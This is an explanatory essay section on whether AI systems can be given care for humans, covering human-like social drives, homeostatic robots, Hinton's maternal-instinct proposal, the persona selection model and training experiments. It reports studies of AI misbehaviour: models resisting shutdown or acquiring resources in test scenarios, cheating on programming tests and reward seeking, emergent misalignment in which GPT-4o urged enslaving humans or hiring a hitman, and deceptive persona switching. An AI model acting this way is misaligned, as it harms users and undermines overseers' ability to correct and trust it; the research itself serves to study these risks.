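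Byrnes could reply that her love lasts because her brain keeps rewarding her for it. He wants to put social drives in the reward function, the part of the program that defines success, where they would keep working however much the AI learned. He and this reader both want something that renews the AI's concern for people, but they disagree about whether character training is strong enough to do that.

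The weakest part of the argument is the forecast that language models can't make open-ended discoveries. Byrnes says a model that read the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn the theory and even the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to invent a field of its own. He may be right, but forecasts about what AI can't do have often soon turned out to be wrong. If this one does, Byrnes can still argue that any AI able to make such discoveries would have become a ruthless consequentialist in the process, though that claim is harder to test before such an AI exists.

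### Which human drives to copy

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks what a programmer should put into the reward function of a brain-like AI. He describes four human drives, which he thinks come from related circuits in the brain:

| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the other person's feelings | Sympathy: their pleasure is rewarding | Schadenfreude: their suffering is rewarding |
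| Response when the other person is thinking about you | Approval: their good opinion is rewarding | Provocation: picking a fight is rewarding |

Byrnes would leave out schadenfreude and provocation. If his account of the brain is right, malice depends on particular drives just as kindness does. A machine with none of the four drives would not want to make people suffer, which supports Pinker's point about dominance, but it would not want to make them happy either.

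Copying sympathy alone could be disastrous, because an AI that wanted only to maximise people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval counteracts this tendency in humans, because it develops into pride in being honest and helpful and into respect for what other people want.

He isn't sure that either drive would work in a machine. One difficulty is deciding who should receive sympathy. Human sympathy responds to faces, voices and touch, and extends reliably to family members but not to bacteria. An AI might fail to sympathize with people, or it might sympathize with teddy bears and spend resources on their welfare.

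Another difficulty is that a superintelligence might have unchecked power. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might know that nobody could ever catch it. He presents the problem as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist says that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can gain a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. The pessimist answers that unchecked power does corrupt people. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in the optimist's opinion, remained sane and humble, but admits that Lee's power was not absolute. Human history can't settle the question, because no human has ever had the power Byrnes is worried about.

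### A body that can be hurt

The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man think care comes from feelings, which come from the need to stay alive. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their 2019 proposal to build robots that regulate themselves as living things do. Living things have to keep their temperature and chemistry within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis, and they sense through feelings when something needs attention. A robot made of soft material full of sensors could detect a cut in its skin and repair it. Man and Damasio think such a robot would develop something like feelings, which would help it deal with situations its programmers had not foreseen.

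They knew that stories about self-protecting robots often end badly for people. They suggested that their robot would be safe as long as it also had empathy, and gave it two rules: feel good, and feel empathy. In a later paper with Christov-Moore, Reggente and others (2023), they went further and called artificial vulnerability and full empathy necessary to prevent sociopathic robots.

They use "full empathy" to mean more than recognising what someone feels. Psychologists call the ability to recognise feelings cognitive empathy, and the tendency to share them affective empathy. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable (2026) applied the distinction to chatbots, which can produce sympathetic words without feeling anything. Damasio told her that an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself.

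Crable describes one way to build this, in which programmers would choose internal variables to represent the AI's "health" and make the AI try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio has received a US patent for the idea, but Crable reports no experiment with it. This version also makes little use of vulnerability, because if programmers decide which actions damage the AI's health, the health score works much like an ordinary penalty for bad behaviour.

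Another doubt is whether a machine that regulates itself would feel anything. The robot vacuum cleaner in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) returns to its charging station when its battery runs low and restores its balance, but few people would say that it had felt hungry.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that the right kind of body could lead an agent to care for others without a separate rule requiring it. An agent that can die has a reason to keep its options open, because death removes all of them. Other agents can add to its options by cooperating or reduce them by competing, so over a long enough period it does better if they stay alive and capable. An agent that also can't fully predict or control its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings, so it may start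 to treat reliable partners as part of itself and look after them.

The first half of this argument gives an agent a reason to look after useful partners. A person who is old, ill or slower than a machine may not add to the agent's options. The idea that the self can expand is meant to cover such cases, but it applies only if the person is reliable or closely coordinated with the agent.

### An experiment with two hungry agents

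Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what makes a self-maintaining agent help another. They took the idea for the test from experiments in which a capuchin monkey shared food through a mesh with a monkey that had none.

In their simplest simulation, two agents each have high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, and it stays there until it eats. Only one agent, the possessor, controls the food. It can eat or pass food to its partner, and the run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man trained four kinds of possessor. One kind responded only to its own energy. Another could also see its partner's energy. A third could not see it, but its reward depended partly on its partner's condition, according to the formula

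total need = own need + 0.5 × partner's need

The fourth kind had both the information and the shared need.

Agents that had food but responded only to their own energy rarely passed it, whether or not they could see their partner's energy. Agents that shared their partner's need kept both alive. Among these, the ones that couldn't see when their partner was hungry gave it food too often, while the ones that could see tended to pass food when the partner needed it.

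In a larger version, the possessor had to fetch food and carry it across a row of five positions. It also had to infer its partner's energy from five numbers that stood in for a facial expression. It learned to read these expressions by matching its own expressions to its own energy. Possessors that only inferred their partner's need kept the pair alive for an average of 342 steps. Those with the shared need averaged 2,147 steps, and those with both averaged 2,812.

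The agents helped when Yoshida and Man put the partner's need into the reward. Knowing that the partner was hungry and having a body that could go hungry had not been enough. The researchers gave the partner's need a weight of 0.5, which happens to equal the relatedness of full siblings. Evolution gives animals something like that weight indirectly, over many generations, but a programmer can set it directly.

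The experiment is also weak evidence against the idea that vulnerability by itself leads to care. The possessor did not learn to feed its partner, even though its own run ended when the partner starved. The evidence is weak because the possessor was rewarded for reducing need, not for lasting longer, so an early end carried no penalty. An agent that valued its own future might have learned to feed its partner, at least while its own survival depended on the partner's.

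Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation of an agent and its pet in which the agent gave up some of its freedom of movement so that the pet could move more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but it behaved this way when the researchers included the pet's states among those it tried to keep varied, so they had still made the pet matter to it.

### Empathy or self-protection?

Plenty of animals, such as crocodiles, can starve or bleed to death and yet have no sympathy for others. Humans also differ in how much sympathy they have. In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used questionnaires and games to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 318 people. Enjoying other people's pain was the best predictor of a high combined score. High scorers were, if anything, slightly better at recognising what others felt. All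 of them had bodies that could be hurt, so a vulnerable body is not enough to produce sympathy.

A vulnerable body gives an agent something to protect, and Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". But they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world might be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable agent might accept correction because it shared some of our priorities. Di Paolo's enactive account also ties desire to self-maintenance, and he expected his robot to put its own existence first.

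Yoshida and Man's formula shows how the two motives would compete. The larger version squares each agent's energy shortfall and gives the partner's half weight. If we consider just the next piece of food, the agent holding it does better by giving it away only when its partner's shortfall is roughly twice its own. If they are equally hungry, the agent holding the food eats it. A robot built this way would help a person in great need, but it would keep the last of the electricity if its own need were about as great as the person's.

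The formula also allows for a possessor that has no need of its own and is rewarded only for feeding its partner, but Yoshida and Man did not test one. Such an agent would have no reason to keep the food for itself. So concern for others may not require self-concern in a machine, even though the two developed together in animals.

Damasio could reply that an agent with no needs would not understand what it was helping with. The experiment partly supports this, because the possessor learned to read its partner's expressions by first learning to read its own. Language models, however, have learned to recognise feelings from text. They may not feel hunger, but they know that hungry people want food. Whether that knowledge is enough for reliable care depends on what they have learned to do with it.

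### Mothers and babies

Hinton expects any smart AI to try to stay alive and to get more control, and he wants to give it a stronger motive, which is care for people. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that since people could not dominate such a machine, they should make it care for them as a mother cares for her baby (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He called that relationship the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

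Hinton also addressed the worry that a superintelligence would remove its maternal instinct. He said most of these AI mothers would not want to get rid of it, because they would not want us to die. Agents' tendency to guard their goals is usually treated as a danger, but here it would be reassuring, since an AI that really cared about people would have a reason to go on caring.

He has repeated the proposal several times since. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that he told a conference in Toronto in 2026 that AIs must care more about us than about themselves, and that only caring AIs could protect us from rogue ones. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". He made the comparison again at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. International Business Times UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is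 'Toast'* (2026) pointed out that nobody has a reliable method for doing what he proposes.

LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of one he had supported for years. According to The Decoder, he wants AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails built into their design. These would include empathy and subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. He compares the guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave animals.

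The two proposals differ over who would be in charge. LeCun wants AI to be subservient to humans, while Hinton thinks attempts to keep a superintelligence subservient will fail. Some items on LeCun's list are also much harder to specify than others. A programmer can at least begin to define what it means to run someone over, but nobody knows how to write empathy as a rule. Byrnes has argued that LeCun's design leaves this problem unsolved.

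Others at the 2026 Ai4 conference responded to the wider fear behind Hinton's proposal. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who shared a panel with him, objected to "doomerism" and described AI as a powerful tool that people could use well or badly. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", took a view closer to Hinton's. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) quotes him as saying that current models are "not evil" but "amoral", and that developers should make them care about humanity.

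The comparison with mothers has weaknesses of its own. A mother gets up at night to meet her baby's needs, but she overrules many of its wishes, such as wanting to play with a knife. Adults might find that kind of care a poor substitute for control. Mothers and babies are also not quite the only model we have of the less intelligent directing the more intelligent. Employers often direct people cleverer than themselves, though the difference in intelligence is small.

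Maternal care is selective as well. A mother bear is devoted to her cubs and very dangerous to anyone who gets between her and them. If an AI regarded only its users, or the people of one country, as its babies, a strong maternal instinct could make it more hostile to everyone else. Hinton hopes countries will cooperate on the problem because they all want AI that supports people. But no human mother treats all of humanity as her family, and the AI would have to do so for his proposal to be safe.

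An AI that cared for all humans like a mother might still care for them badly. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the danger that a powerful AI would spoil people and make them passive. Good caregiving aims to help someone become capable of caring and of living an engaged life. Hinton seems to want this too, since according to one of his slides in Toronto, the AI should want humans to realise their full potential. The paper adds that care is morally neutral, because a drug cartel also cares about its work. Telling an AI to care therefore doesn't settle what it should care about or how.

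### Training concern for others

Some researchers have tried to change how existing AI systems treat others. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) tests a method based on the idea that empathy involves representing other people the same way as oneself. The researchers gave a language model two matching prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else. They measured how much the model's internal activity differed between the two, then adjusted the model to reduce the difference.

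They trained three models this way, five times each with different random starting points, which took about 65 minutes in total. They then gave each trained version 250 examples of a written scenario that tests whether it would deceive someone, and deceptive answers became much less common.

The method takes little compute, and it changes something inside the model as well as its answers. But a model can become more honest without caring more about people. It might deceive less because it has become worse at distinguishing what it knows from what another person knows, which a good helper needs to do. The comparison to empathy also has a problem, because treating others as you treat yourself protects them only if you treat yourself well. If a model gives its own condition no weight, complete overlap would lead it to give other people's condition no weight either.

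Lulla and colleagues also trained models in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned seven language models on answers to personality questionnaires, filled in as an extremely manipulative (Machiavellian), narcissistic or psychopathic person would. The smallest training set had 36 answers. They also made "light" versions by reversing the answers. Before this training, the models approved of harmful actions in 22.3 per cent of dilemmas where the harm was wrong by any ordinary standard. The versions trained on all three traits approved in 44.3 per cent, and the Machiavellian versions in 54.0 per cent.

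The light versions scored 1.89 on a five-point scale of dark traits, compared with 2.73 for the original models. But concern may be harder to add than to remove. Lulla told Crable that when she prompted the chatbots to be very caring, they became roughly neutral, less empathetic than one might expect. The questionnaires are also a poor guide to what a model would do. The original models rated themselves 4.53 out of 5 for sharing other people's feelings, even though they have no bodies.

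*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a different design, in which a neural network learns care and puts that care ahead of its own reward. Unlike the fixed penalty in the hundred-day job, this limit on the network's behaviour should hold however valuable its other goals become. But it would protect people only from what the network had learned to recognise as harm.

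## The view that training on human writing gives an AI human motives

Language models learn from the writing of people, most of whom had families, friends and some sense of right and wrong. On this view, a model learns from that writing much of what a person gets from growing up among other people, so engineers who want an AI to care about people may already have something to build on.

Motives inherited from human writing would not depend on shared genes, just as an adoptive parent's love does not. If a model learned something from text that worked like a parent's response to a child's distress, its origin in human culture could partly substitute for biological kinship.

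A model could be "like family" by resembling people, with motives similar to theirs, or by being attached to them, as children are to their parents. Nearly all the evidence is about resemblance. Resemblance does not rule out hostility, since people resemble one another very closely and have still fought many wars.

### How a predictor comes to play a character

Anthropic published the fullest version of the argument in February 2026, in an essay by its researchers Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah. They call it the persona selection model. A persona is the character a language model enacts, including its traits and apparent motives. The researchers don't claim to have originated the idea, which others had discussed for several years.

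The process begins in pretraining. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model that had only been pretrained completed a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know. After training on billions of such passages, it can imitate a huge range of people and fictional characters, including the AIs of science fiction.

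When developers give the model a conversation between a user and an assistant, the assistant is one more character for it to imitate. Anthropic calls this character the Assistant.

The later stages of training, called post-training, change the Assistant's character. For each training example, Anthropic suggests asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because training will make the Assistant more like that character. Suppose a company wants its model to keep some instructions confidential. It could train the model to answer "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie, so Anthropic expects it to produce an Assistant more willing to lie about other things. By the same reasoning, rewarding honesty in a few thousand conversations should produce an Assistant that is also honest in conversations nobody tested.

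Training might instead build a new kind of agent that only sounds like a helpful person. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, and compares training to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates rather than producing new ones each time. A network that can already imitate thousands of people needs only a small change to play a helpful one.

Some odd behaviour fits this account. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers seem unlikely to have rewarded that, but a human shopkeeper might well say something similar. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of a sentence stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered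 in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Better evidence comes from inside the networks, where researchers found a pattern of activity that tracks how far a model is behaving as the Assistant. The same pattern exists in models before post-training, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control particular character traits. So post-training seems to use characters that were already in the model. However, Anthropic warns that parts of a network left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than parts that post-training created, so researchers may be finding the reused parts because they can recognise them.

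### Pope and Belrose's optimism

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose drew a more hopeful conclusion from how developers train these systems. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, a figure Byrnes quotes in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Pope and Belrose expect a model to learn a society's basic values early, well before it is capable enough to be dangerous. They argue that these values can't be very complicated, because nearly everyone in the society understands them and children learn them within a few years. They also point out that moral judgements appear throughout human writing.

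Pope and Belrose also base an argument on developers' access to the network, which they call a white box. Developers can calculate how each weight affected an answer and adjust all the weights directly, whereas a parent can reward or punish a child's behaviour but can't directly adjust the child's brain. Pope and Belrose think this access leaves little room for a secret plot, because whatever part of the network carried the plot would contribute nothing to the score, and training would tend to change that part into something that did.

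Byrnes answered that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it. Belrose found the comparison puzzling, and it is loose, since brains may not learn the way networks do. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects more simply that having the weights is very different from understanding what happens in them, and that research into their meaning is slow. A developer can calculate how to change billions of numbers to raise a score without knowing what any of them does. Direct access to the weights therefore helps with faults that affect the score, but it gives much less protection against faults that would appear only in situations training never covered.

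Belrose has said that the case for optimism does not require future AI to resemble a language model, so long as developers shape it by adjusting its weights directly. The argument based on access to the weights is therefore broader than Anthropic's, which applies only to systems that begin by predicting people. The argument about timing still requires that a system be exposed to human values early, and training on human writing is the obvious way to do that.

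### What else the writing contains

Human writing is full of cruelty, and much of what people have written about AI is about machines that turn on their makers. When Anthropic's researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, the model named the goal as making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the stock example in discussions of AI takeover. The opening phrase strongly prompted the model to name a secret goal, so the answer isn't evidence that it had one. The answer does suggest that a model gets its idea of what a secretive AI would want from human writing about AI.

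A language model has no body, but by imitating people it could still pick up habits they have because of theirs, including the fear of death. Zador and LeCun argued that a machine without an evolutionary past would have no survival instinct, which is plausible for a machine built from scratch. But a language model learns from writing in which nearly all the authors and characters want to live. Anthropic lists comfort with being turned off or modified among the traits that rarely appear in fiction, and thinks developers will have to write new examples of it.

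A human-like Assistant might have human reasons for hostility. People who believe others have mistreated them often want revenge. Anthropic suggests that a model might portray the Assistant as resenting its developers, or humanity in general, if its training implied that they had made the Assistant work without its consent. This could happen whether or not the model had any feelings.

### Emergent misalignment

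The best evidence that language models can turn hostile in a human-like way comes from an accidental discovery. Jan Betley and his co-authors published it as a preprint in February 2025. A longer version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), followed in *Nature*.

Researchers took GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, and trained it further on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer contained code with a security hole but did not mention it. On new tasks, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

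The researchers then asked the retrained model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o rate how harmful the answers were. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave none. Its answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans, a suggestion that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and a suggestion that a user who had had enough of their husband consider a hitman. The researchers named this unexpected result emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

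Models that the researchers trained in much the same way on secure code did not become hostile. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Since the insecure code was identical, the code alone can't have caused the hostility, and the researchers suspect that the intention it seemed to reveal mattered.

They also tested models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models complied with such requests but showed no similar ill will towards ordinary users. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they volunteered malicious advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

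Persona selection offers a neat explanation. Suppose a model starts out nearly certain that the Assistant is a careful helper but allows some chance that it is careless or malicious. Each example of insecure code that nobody asked for is evidence about which it is:

| Character | Share at the start | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Share after one example | Share after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
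| Careful | 90% | 1% | 20% | Under 0.1% |
| Careless | 9% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 20% | 75% |

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the ordinary way to update a belief. Each new share is the old share multiplied by the chance of the behaviour, then scaled so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have been about equally likely to write it, and the shares would hardly have changed. That matches the comparison in which users requested the code.

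The calculation also implies that 6,000 examples should leave no doubt that the Assistant is malicious, yet GPT-4o gave acceptable answers 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic itself considers the literal version of the idea, in which training simply updates a model's beliefs about who is speaking, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Later experiments mostly support this picture. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it generate 14,927 sequences of numbers, which often included ones with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The trained model was also misaligned, particularly when questions had a format similar to the training data. Training on numbers from a model with no such instruction had almost no effect. Another team found a feature in GPT-4o, a recurring pattern of activity, that they named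 the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the misalignment apparently drew on characters the model had already learned to represent.

The effect also appeared in a model with no post-training, so safety training isn't necessary for it. The researchers had to hide their questions inside a programming task to get answers from that model, which makes its exact figures hard to interpret. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training helps predict its score on that question afterwards. This also suggests that the training draws on something already present.

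In these experiments a model recommends harm when it has nothing to gain, which is about as close to malice as AI has come. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and say it isn't directed at a goal. Byrnes traced malice to particular drives in the brain, and Pinker traced the urge to dominate to particular circuits. GPT-4o doesn't have these drives or circuits, but it was trained on a great deal of writing by and about people who do.

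The effect is also fairly fragile. In one follow-up study, the wider misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples contained insecure code, and further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced it. Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

### What models learn from writing about AI

If models base the Assistant partly on the AIs described in their training data, then changing that data should change how they behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in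 *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Such discussion made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, told them that they were AI assistants, and offered two actions. In one scenario, for example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The harmful option was always one that would be useful for many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The models chose it at these rates:

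| What the model had read about AI | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Friendly examples made a much bigger difference than hostile ones, and a bigger difference than removing the subject altogether. Many of the friendly documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it won't take it. Removing the subject takes away these good examples along with the bad ones.

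The differences shrank after post-training but did not disappear. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on friendly documents chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on hostile documents now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because earlier exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to correct in later training. The researchers' forum post, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that after further training on harmless material, the models lost some of the improvement from post-training and drifted back towards their earlier behaviour.

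Choosing between two written options is very different from acting. These models were too weak to work as agents, and the researchers did not give them the reinforcement learning on computer-checkable tasks that leading companies now use. The friendly documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on harmful examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test closer to commercial practice. The company trained a model similar to its o4-mini on the same kinds of document, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The harm from the hostile documents tended to disappear. Some differences in the model's multiple-choice answers and chat responses lasted, but they did not carry over consistently to tests in which it acted as an agent.

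Documents about an AI's character can also change what the AI learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the values their developers intended them to have, then fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. Fine-tuning examples usually don't explain why the Assistant behaves as it does, and the documents seem to supply a reason.

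### Predicting people without becoming like them

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, do not expect an AI's resemblance or attachment to humans to save us. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, on the book's website, they consider the hope that human preferences will "rub off" on a system that reads so much human writing and talks to so many people. They think an AI's preferences will be related to ours only in a "tangential, strange, and complicated way".

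They compare training to evolution. Natural selection in effect trained humans to leave descendants, but most people care far more about things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex and good food. Contraception lets people have sex without having children. In the same way, an AI trained to be kind might end up caring about something that merely accompanied kindness in the training examples.

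Predicting people also doesn't require sharing their motives, as the example of the confidence trickster showed. A model could represent David's ambition perfectly without being ambitious, and could likewise represent kindness without being kind.

Anthropic's account requires post-training to settle on one character and the network's behaviour to follow from that character's motives. The network doesn't have to share every motive it can predict, and it couldn't, since David and Linda want different people to get the job. An actor who can play a drunk while sober endangers the production only if he has plans of his own and means to act on them. The objection therefore depends on whether a language model has plans of its own, separate from the character's.

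Pope and Belrose's argument about access exposes a weak point in the comparison with evolution. Selection could shape brains only indirectly, by changing genes. Developers adjust the network itself, and by then it already has concepts such as honesty that they can work with. However, emergent misalignment shows how badly people can misjudge what a model will learn from its training. GPT-4o learned to behave like a villain, a familiar kind of character. That is a reason to worry about hostility, but it is also some evidence against the idea that a model's motives will be alien.

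Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument about attachment. Nearly all mammals and birds look after their young, but the young look after their parents in only a few species. Humans do so for reasons particular to our history. Children depended on adults for many years and stayed in large groups, where older people passed on knowledge and helped to raise the next generation, so someone who kept a parent alive was helping their own siblings and children. None of this applies to an AI. A model's training data includes writing about dutiful sons and daughters, but the character that companies train it to play is closer to a helpful professional than to a devoted child.

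Yudkowsky and Soares add that we would probably regret it if an AI regarded us as its parents. It could understand exactly what people mean by a child's duty and still care about its own version of that duty, which might involve keeping humans alive against their will. In forecasting this, they assume the AI would have enough power to impose its imperfect copy of love.

### Does reinforcement learning wear the character away?

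Byrnes attributes the kindness of today's language models to imitation, and expects that kindness to fade as more of their abilities come from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning need not change a model's character much. If the model already plays a character, the easiest way to earn more reward may be to make that character better at mathematics without changing its manners. But nothing guarantees this. Programs that began with random weights and saw no human games have learned to play Go better than any human, so whatever makes them aim at winning can't have come from imitating people. Anthropic concedes that enough reinforcement learning might also give a language model goals that don't come from imitation. Its researchers had not found their account any less useful during 2025, despite the growth in such training, but they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement.

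Several experiments in 2026 tested the question more directly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an OpenAI model to follow written principles, including avoiding harm and never cheating on a test, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking them. Halfway through one experiment, models trained on the principles gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of one kind of dangerous request, compared with 82 per cent for the original model after the same rewards. By the end there was hardly any difference.

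Some of the character did survive. Models rewarded for cheating on programming tasks still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks of a different kind. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models with character training first argued that their principles didn't apply, for instance because the object in question was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34 per cent of its harmful answers. People with a conscience often reason this way when they want to do something wrong, so a model can apparently keep a human-like character and still learn to do what that character should have prevented.

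Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a motive can be very easy to displace. They trained a model on documents about an imaginary charter for sending out trading ships on fair principles, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later favoured different choices, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent, although in conversation the second model endorsed the charter about as much as the first had.

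They also replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning, using a different model. With worked examples, the charter documents had raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 per cent, but with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8 per cent. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable ship. An invented shipping charter is much shallower than a character built from most of human literature, so the result may exaggerate how easily a company's training could be undone. It still suggests that what a model professes is poor evidence of what it will do.

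Reinforcement learning may also give a model an aim that nobody wrote into its character. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. What they had read about the grader's reward criteria affected their behaviour more than it affected the original models' behaviour. A model that had learned only one trick, such as skipping the difficult tests, would not need to respond to such information. The two models seem to have moved some way towards seeking reward in general, which is the kind of change Byrnes predicts.

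*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks respond less to instructions to adopt a persona, such as a carpenter or a kindergartener, than models trained in other ways. Either side could cite this result, because the training may have made the models' usual character more stable or made them worse at playing any character.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. When OpenAI mixed a small share of examples that rewarded beneficial traits into its standard reinforcement learning data, the model's behaviour improved in situations well outside those examples. According to Khursheed and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of training on documents about a model's principles lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They also cite work in which the effects of training against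 scheming weakened only slightly when developers later trained for ability.

Byrnes is right that reinforcement learning can override what a model got from imitation, and in these experiments it could do so quickly. But this doesn't mean it must. The worst results came when training rewarded bad behaviour, and the best when it rewarded good behaviour or something unrelated. Companies don't intend to reward cheating, but they reward it anyway when a model can pass their tests by cheating. All these experiments used far less reinforcement learning than a superintelligence might need, so they can't show whether his longer-term forecast is right.

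### What might be behind the character

A kind Assistant is less reassuring if the language model playing that character has aims of its own. Anthropic describes a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. People who take this view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character but has no purpose of its own, so all the motives belong to the Assistant.

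An intermediate possibility is that training creates a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. Suppose a company rewards a model for keeping users talking. The model might learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention, even though none of the characters wants to do so. Deception could arise in the same way. In Anthropic's example, a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be sincere, but the user would still get a false impression of what the model knows.

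One experiment counts against both the view that the network is a neutral predictor and the view that it hides an alien agent. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was flipping a coin. Heads meant that Claude would get a probability puzzle, and tails meant that it would have to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. Claude had to continue the user's message, not reply to it, so the Assistant's preferences should have been irrelevant. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. So the network is no longer neutral, but the preference it showed was the Assistant's own dislike of doing harm, with no sign of anything alien. Such models also usually just continue the document when Anthropic's researchers give them text that isn't a conversation, which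 is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent that is always pursuing something.

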